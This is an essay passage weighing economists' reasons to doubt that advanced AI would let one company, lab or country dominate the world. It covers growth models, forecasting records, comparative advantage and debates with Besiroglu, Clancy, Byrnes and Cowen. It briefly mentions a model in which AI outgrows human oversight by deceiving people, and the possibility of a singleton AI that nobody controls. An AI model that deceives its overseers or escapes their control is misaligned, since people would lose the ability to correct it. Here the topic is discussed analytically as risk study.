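Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction of AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Predictions for several other tests were also close, though forecasters underestimated AI's score on a hacking test by 20 points.

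Todd's results are a reason to distrust the low odds that economists and superforecasters put on rapid progress, but they don't test any forecast about concentration. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. The forecast would have been off by the same amount whether one company had earned all of that money or each had earned half.

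Predictions about the wider economy have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. People who expected AI and computing to transform growth have been wrong so far. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that American growth would soon exceed 3.5 per cent a year. FAI, an American think tank, points out in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) that between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004 and 2021. FAI adds that Kurzweil's two main books thank many scientists and business people but apparently no economists, so the neglect was mutual.

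In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania makes the same distinction between the prediction that AI will improve quickly, which has proved correct, and the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not yet. The deadlines for some of the bolder predictions have not passed. Elon Musk forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. FAI, discussing his forecast in January 2026, calculated that a quarter of growth at an annual rate of 5 per cent would not be unusual, but that even one quarter at 10 per cent would be strong evidence of a break with the past, unless the economy was recovering from a crisis.

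### Work since 2024

The complaints of 2018 to 2021 are now partly out of date. Much of the research Tadepalli cites on automated AI research and growth appeared between 2024 and 2026, some of it through the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main outlet for American economists' working papers. Drew Fudenberg, who helped model patent races in the early 1980s, has applied similar methods to a race between AI developers. But many of the new studies are working papers or think-tank reports that other economists have had little time to test. Most of the new work is about how fast AI or the economy will grow. Far fewer studies, including those by Sytsma, Burtsev, and Imas and colleagues, model whether one country, laboratory or firm would get far ahead of the others.

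## The reasons economists give for doubt, and how well they hold

There are few studies of who would get ahead, so economists who doubt that one party could dominate rely mostly on general reasons, seven of which come up often. A reason counts here as evidence if the world would probably look different were the doubters wrong, and as a habit of the discipline if economists would believe it either way.

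### A century and a half of steady growth

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones's list of inventions from that period, which includes electric lighting, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Some of these automated parts of research, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. No country or company kept electricity to itself, and the other inventions spread too.

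In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI, debated whether AI would cause explosive growth, which they defined in *The Great Inflection* as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least ten years. A decade at 20 per cent a year brings as much growth as about 90 years at 2 per cent. Assuming that AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

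Besiroglu responded to the record of steady growth by looking at a longer period. Growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so a large acceleration is fairly normal over 10,000 years. He thought electricity and computers had not sped up growth because neither could replace people in general. The number of workers and inventors still grew only as fast as people had children, whereas a company can add AI workers as fast as it can buy chips.

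Clancy answered that people have been automating work all along, and used a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones to show why growth might not speed up. Suppose invention requires many tasks, all of them essential, and each takes 1 per cent more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year, the people they replace can move to the remaining tasks, which then get 1 per cent more labour. This offsets the increase in hours needed, so growth stays at 2 per cent.

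Growth accelerates in this model if machines take over tasks much faster, or take over all of them. Suppose they took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year while the required hours still rose by 1 per cent. Growth would reach about 5 per cent after ten years and 20 per cent after 24, when machines would be doing 92 per cent of the tasks. Besiroglu expected automation this fast, because one AI system can learn many jobs at once and extra computing power can substitute for engineers' ingenuity. He thought output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if AI could not do a quarter of tasks. That looks high by Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links. With σ at their value of 0.3, infinitely good machines in three-quarters of the economy would not double output if the displaced workers and equipment stayed idle. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise about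 sevenfold.

Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" instead. Crops need time to grow, and new drugs need clinical trials. An AI might have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because nobody has written down how to do them. Lawyers and plumbers need licences. Some extra intelligence would also go into competition in which rivals' efforts cancel out, such as advertising. Besiroglu answered several of these points, arguing for example that engineers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that simulations could replace some experiments. Clancy replied that he was counting on all the bottlenecks together, so no single one had to be decisive, and that many of the proposed solutions were speculative. He proposed meeting again once income per person had tripled, which would take six years at 20 per cent growth and 55 at 2 per cent.

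The record of steady growth supports the economists' doubts, but less strongly than it seems to. Davidson argues in a 2021 report, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase. Under a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace, 15 decades without a change imply a 6 per cent chance of a change, up or down, in the next decade, and a 24 per cent chance of at least one over the next five decades.

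Steady growth has also taken increasing effort. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so maintaining the same pace of progress requires doubling research over that period. If AI expanded research faster than that, the same history would suggest that growth would accelerate. Even Jones and Tonetti's cautious forecast, which continues the historical pattern of automation, shows growth rising for at least 50 years, though only to 2.5 per cent by 2075.

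The spread of earlier technologies is better evidence against a singleton than the steady growth rate is, because it concerns who benefits. But those technologies spread over decades. If AI compresses decades of progress into a few years, their history is evidence against a singleton only if copying speeds up too.

### Models that reach infinity

Models of growth with advanced AI often imply infinite output by a definite date, and many economists take this as proof that the model is wrong. Robert Solow, who won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, gave a classic version of the complaint before anyone was applying it to AI. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, considered an economy that invests a share s of its output, where output depends on capital K and equals

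K^(1 + h)

If capital and output start out roughly equal, output becomes infinite after about 1/(sh) years. Suppose s is 0.1 and h is 0.05. A 20 per cent increase in capital then raises output by 21 per cent, so close to proportional that statisticians might not notice the difference. Yet output becomes infinite in about 200 years. To postpone that for a million years, h would have to be 0.00001. Solow remarked that predicting a quantity will eventually pass any limit is different from predicting that it will do so "before Christmas".

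He mainly criticized a group of theories that work only if h is exactly 0. If h is slightly higher, output explodes, and if it is slightly lower, growth dies away. He thought h was unlikely to have exactly that value.

Models of AI don't need such luck. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that once AI can replace workers, an economy can use its output to make more of everything that production requires. Let β be the power of capital in production, with AI workers counted as capital. Growth then accelerates whenever

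β + 0.32 > 1

The 0.32 is an estimate of how much research effort still adds to productivity as ideas get harder to find. Any β above 0.68 is enough. β would be 1 if a country could double its output by duplicating every factory and AI worker.

Output in these models still becomes infinite, so they must fail at some point, but a forecast of rapid growth can be right if they hold for long enough. If an economy's growth rate is proportional to the square root of its size and starts at 3 per cent, output becomes infinite in year 67. By year 60 the economy is a hundred times its original size and growing by 30 per cent a year, so the forecast of explosive growth would be right even if the model failed then. But if land or energy ran short when the economy was only ten times its original size, growth would never reach 10 per cent. Economists who object to the infinity therefore need to estimate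 where the limit is, and Erdil and Besiroglu complain that few do.

Erdil and Besiroglu also derive very fast growth from a model that never reaches infinity. Technology stays the same, and doubling both capital and labour exactly doubles output. Growth still passes 30 per cent a year if the cost of an AI that does one person's work is no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output invested. They estimate the cost at $15,000, so investing 20 per cent of output would be enough, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country. But the estimate assumes that AI software is as efficient as the human brain, and that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost is $150,000 and the country would have to invest its entire output.

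Leading growth economists have begun to drop the habit of dismissing a model only because its curve ends in infinity. Jones and Tonetti, for example, have published a scenario with infinite income. Clancy objected more convincingly that every model leaves things out, and that economists choose omissions that do little harm under familiar conditions but might matter far from them. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against placing much confidence in that figure. Clancy's objection also applies to a forecast of 2 per cent growth in a world where machines can do all the work, so it supports a wide range of forecasts without favouring the low ones.

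### AI as capital

Economists usually classify AI as capital, like a lathe or a lorry. This describes today's systems well, since they have owners who pay for the chips and keep the profits. Past machines also tended to raise wages, because somebody had to run them. If AI is capital, only its owners could use it to dominate anyone, and owners have to obey the law.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that training in economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. He used "AGI" to mean AI that could start and run a company, do research and learn to use an unfamiliar robot about as well as an ambitious adult. He conceded that no such AI existed yet and made four points about what would happen if it did.

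He began by objecting that the words "labour" and "capital" carry too many assumptions. AGI wouldn't be made of flesh, but it would resemble labour in most of the ways that matter to an economy. For example, it could find work for itself and adapt when the work changed.

Next, Byrnes argued that the market for AGI would never settle at a stable price. When a country's population grows, wages need not fall in the long run, because more people find more things worth doing. When a factory makes more of a product, each unit tends to cost less. AGI would have both properties. Suppose an AGI earns $120,000 a year and costs $100,000 a year to run, and that the running cost falls by 20 per cent each time the number of AGIs doubles. After ten doublings, it costs about $11,000 a year and still earns $120,000, so companies have more reason to build another one than they had at the start. As a precedent,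 Byrnes cited the human population, which has grown from a few thousand to 8 billion.

His third point was that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can miss a transformation. If a new technology is very cheap and regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive, measured growth may be modest even as life changes completely. Finally, he said economics courses teach people to expect mutually beneficial trade and to forget that a strong enough party can sometimes do better by killing others and taking what they own.

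Economists who answered Byrnes were divided. One professor of economics agreed, and proposed replacing the division between labour and capital with one between physical work and information processing. Another economist admitted that the profession finds it hard to imagine machines that don't simply make workers more productive. A critic pointed to the growing number of economists who study transformative AI. He or she thought the real disagreement was over whether superintelligence was likely within a decade or so, which most academics in other fields also doubt. Byrnes replied that people plan for the climate of 2100, so a distant date wouldn't explain the lack of interest.

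Others challenged the economics. A market can balance supply and demand at every moment while the price and quantity keep changing, so rapid growth doesn't contradict equilibrium. Shortages of chips or electricity could also make each further AGI more expensive, at least for a time. In the example above, the expansion stops if scarce chips push the yearly cost past $120,000. One respondent said that if AI transformed most industries, the change would show up in GDP. Another asked who would buy the output, since machines don't consume anything for its own sake. Byrnes answered that an AI could spend money on a project such as curing cancer, the way Jeff Bezos spends money on rockets.

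The critics were right about equilibrium, and Erdil and Besiroglu's model shows that ordinary economics can model what Byrnes described. In their model, AI workers do the same jobs as people, but investors can build more of them, as they can with capital. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests a similar change to Jones and Tonetti's model, adding digital workers as a third input that grows with spending on AI.

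Economists thus call AI "capital" mostly out of habit, since we can't infer from the label what AI will be able to do. The assumption that AI will obey its owners matters more to singleton scenarios. The danger is that one owner gets too much power if the assumption is true, though if it is false, the singleton could be an AI that nobody controls. Economists have little evidence on which is more likely.

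### Gains from trade

Byrnes's last point was aimed at comparative advantage, one of the oldest results in economics. Suppose a leader needs 1 hour to design a chip and 2 hours to make a chair, while a follower needs 100 hours and 10 hours. The leader is better at both, but both gain if they exchange a chair for a design. The leader gets a chair for 1 hour's work instead of 2, and the follower gets a design for 10 hours' work instead of 100. This suggests that even a company or country that is far better at everything would leave others in business, because its time is better spent on what it does best.

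The argument is valid, but it depends on the leader's time being scarce. Suppose the leader can add another worker, an AI with a robot body, for $1 an hour. The leader can then make a chair for $2 and won't pay anyone more than that for one. The follower, who takes 10 hours to make a chair, earns at most 20 cents an hour. Trade still benefits the follower, but it doesn't pay enough to live on. Followers could go back to trading among themselves and be no poorer than before, as long as they kept their land, energy and materials.

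Whether followers would keep their gains from trade depends on property rights, which the theory of trade takes for granted. If all future trade with a follower is worth $5 billion to the leader, and seizing everything the follower owns would bring in $30 billion at a cost of $10 billion, a purely selfish leader would seize it. Fear of nuclear weapons or moral scruples might still stop the leader, but those reasons are separate from the gains from trade.

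Comparative advantage is good evidence that a leader won't drive everyone else out of business just by being better at everything. It doesn't show that the leader won't use force, though people habitually assume it does. It also doesn't rule out a singleton, since a world government would be one even if millions of independent firms still traded with one another.

### The demand for a model

On an economics podcast in May 2023, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, challenged people who fear an AI catastrophe to put their argument into a mathematical model (quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*). He compared AI with COVID and climate change, where anyone can examine the models, dispute their assumptions and test them against data. He said nobody had produced a single such model in some 20 years of discussion about AGI.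 He also thought the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023).

This request is reasonable because a weak step is easy to miss in a vague argument. A reply in a LessWrong thread on the challenge illustrated this by comparing two processes. In a computer game about building factories, miners supply the material for more miners, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into software, can also improve itself by recompiling its own code with better settings, but each round gains less and the improvement soon stops. Both fit the description "recursive self-improvement". Telling them apart requires a model of how much each round adds, and the respondent offered $300 for one.

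Another respondent doubted that data could settle the matter, arguing that ten million years ago nobody could have fitted a model to show that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. No trend would have revealed the danger, because it depended on weapons that did not yet exist.

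A few people built models anyway. In one, the alignment of AI with human aims improves at first, then collapses once AI gets better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. Cowen agreed with its maker that it was cool but not actual evidence. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* starts from a standard model of people trading fixed stocks of goods, and its author didn't expect to change many minds. In November 2023 Jones, a leading growth economist, published *The A.I. Dilemma*, which weighs the extra growth AI might bring against the risk of human extinction. The paper helps in deciding how much risk to accept, but it takes the size of the risk as given and doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen, which is what Cowen had asked.

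Cowen's complaint that no model exists is out of date, at least for the steps towards a singleton. By 2026 economists and others had modelled races between laboratories, countries that outgrow their rivals, and firms with no natural limit to their size. These models still lack data. Sytsma had to guess a wide range for how strongly a country's AI improves itself, Burtsev used illustrative numbers, and nobody has estimated how decisive a conflict over AI would be.

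The economists who expect slow change have a similar problem. Coey notes that Jones and Tonetti's model, which relies on ChatGPT to estimate when past automation happened, would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. It spreads innovation over all tasks, although companies have good reason to focus it on bottlenecks. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. It also assumes that research will work as it has for the past 40 years. Coey concedes that suggesting changes that would fix these flaws is much easier than building them into a working model.

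Wanting a model is good scientific practice, but treating the lack of one as evidence of safety is an unjustified habit, because the danger doesn't depend on whether anyone has modeled it.

### Pascal's mugging

Naudé worried that people who take AI catastrophe seriously are falling for Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises $1 million in return for a wallet containing $10, and even a one in 10,000 chance that he will keep his promise is enough to justify handing it over. Naudé mentions two ways to resist. The victim can limit how much he values any outcome. If no sum is worth more to him than $50,000, a one in 10,000 chance of the $1 million is worth only $5, so he keeps his wallet. Or he can ignore very small probabilities altogether.

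Neither remedy helps if the probability isn't small. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median chance of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. These answers are opinions, and the effect of the wording shows that they are loosely held. But people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that in any given year, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

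The economic route to a singleton requires four steps: a lead that rivals can't close, growth to most of the world economy, an organisation that holds together at that size, and control over armed forces. If each step has an even chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 6 per cent. If each has a one in ten chance, the result is one in 10,000, exactly the mugger's odds. Someone who calls the subject a mugging has therefore already decided that most of the steps are unlikely, so their objection depends on the case against those steps. The charge is fair against anyone who admits the odds are minute and relies on the size of the disaster to make up for it.

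Naudé spent much of a paper on the singularity, though he wrote that he might himself be succumbing to Pascal's mugging by giving it his time.

### What careers reward

Economists can study AI's effect on jobs by comparing firms that bought the technology with firms that didn't, but they have no similar comparison for a world in which one company took over. This gives a young researcher who needs publications good reason to study jobs, and most economic research on AI in the late 2010s did concern the labour market. Arthur's struggle to publish his simple model of lock-in suggests that even a theory that later becomes standard can be hard to get into journals.

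However, there is little direct evidence that careers caused the neglect. Economists might have avoided the singleton because it was hard to study, because they thought it absurd, or because AI was much weaker then. Time horizons are easier to document. Fisher and Severini note that Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is one of the lowest, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and was sceptical of anyone who claimed to see further. That limit is defensible for a numerical forecast, but a ten-year forecast can't rule out what might happen in year 15.

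Career incentives can explain why economists are silent, but they don't make a singleton less likely. Some people who predict that AI will transform everything also have career incentives, since they work for companies that sell it.

The incentives may be changing. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Fortune (2026) read it as an admission that economists were dangerously behind even in working out what questions to ask. The statement had nearly 2,000 signatures within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

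### Doubting the capability and doubting the concentration

Both Cowen and Acemoglu signed the statement, which concerns how powerful AI may become and what it could do to jobs and living standards. It doesn't mention one company or country dominating the others, so they could sign without accepting anything about a singleton. Ajay Agrawal, one of its organisers, came closest to that subject in a comment quoted in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). He said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or "severely concentrates wealth" depends on political and economic choices.

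The statement's critics didn't necessarily doubt AI's abilities either. The economist John Cochrane accepted that AI might have big effects, but Axios quotes him mocking the idea that policymakers should steer it before they know what they are doing.

Steady growth and the suspicion of infinite output are reasons to doubt how far AI will transform the economy, the question on which Karger and colleagues found most of the disagreement among experts. They have little to do with concentration. If output grew by 30 per cent a year in every country, the growth economists would be wrong, but no one would have pulled ahead. A single laboratory or army could also gain a decisive lead before the growth figures changed at all.

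The spread of earlier technologies and the gains from trade are reasons to doubt concentration, and an economist could hold both even after accepting that AI will soon do every job. Classifying AI as capital affects both questions because it assumes that AI will keep needing people and that its owners will stay in charge. The demand for a model, Pascal's mugging and career incentives help explain how much attention economists give the subject, but they don't make either outcome more or less likely.

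Accepting that AI will be this capable could even increase the danger of concentration. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe AI will transform society also feel pressure to develop it first. If governments and companies came to believe this, they would have more reason to race and less reason to share their findings, whether or not the belief was correct.
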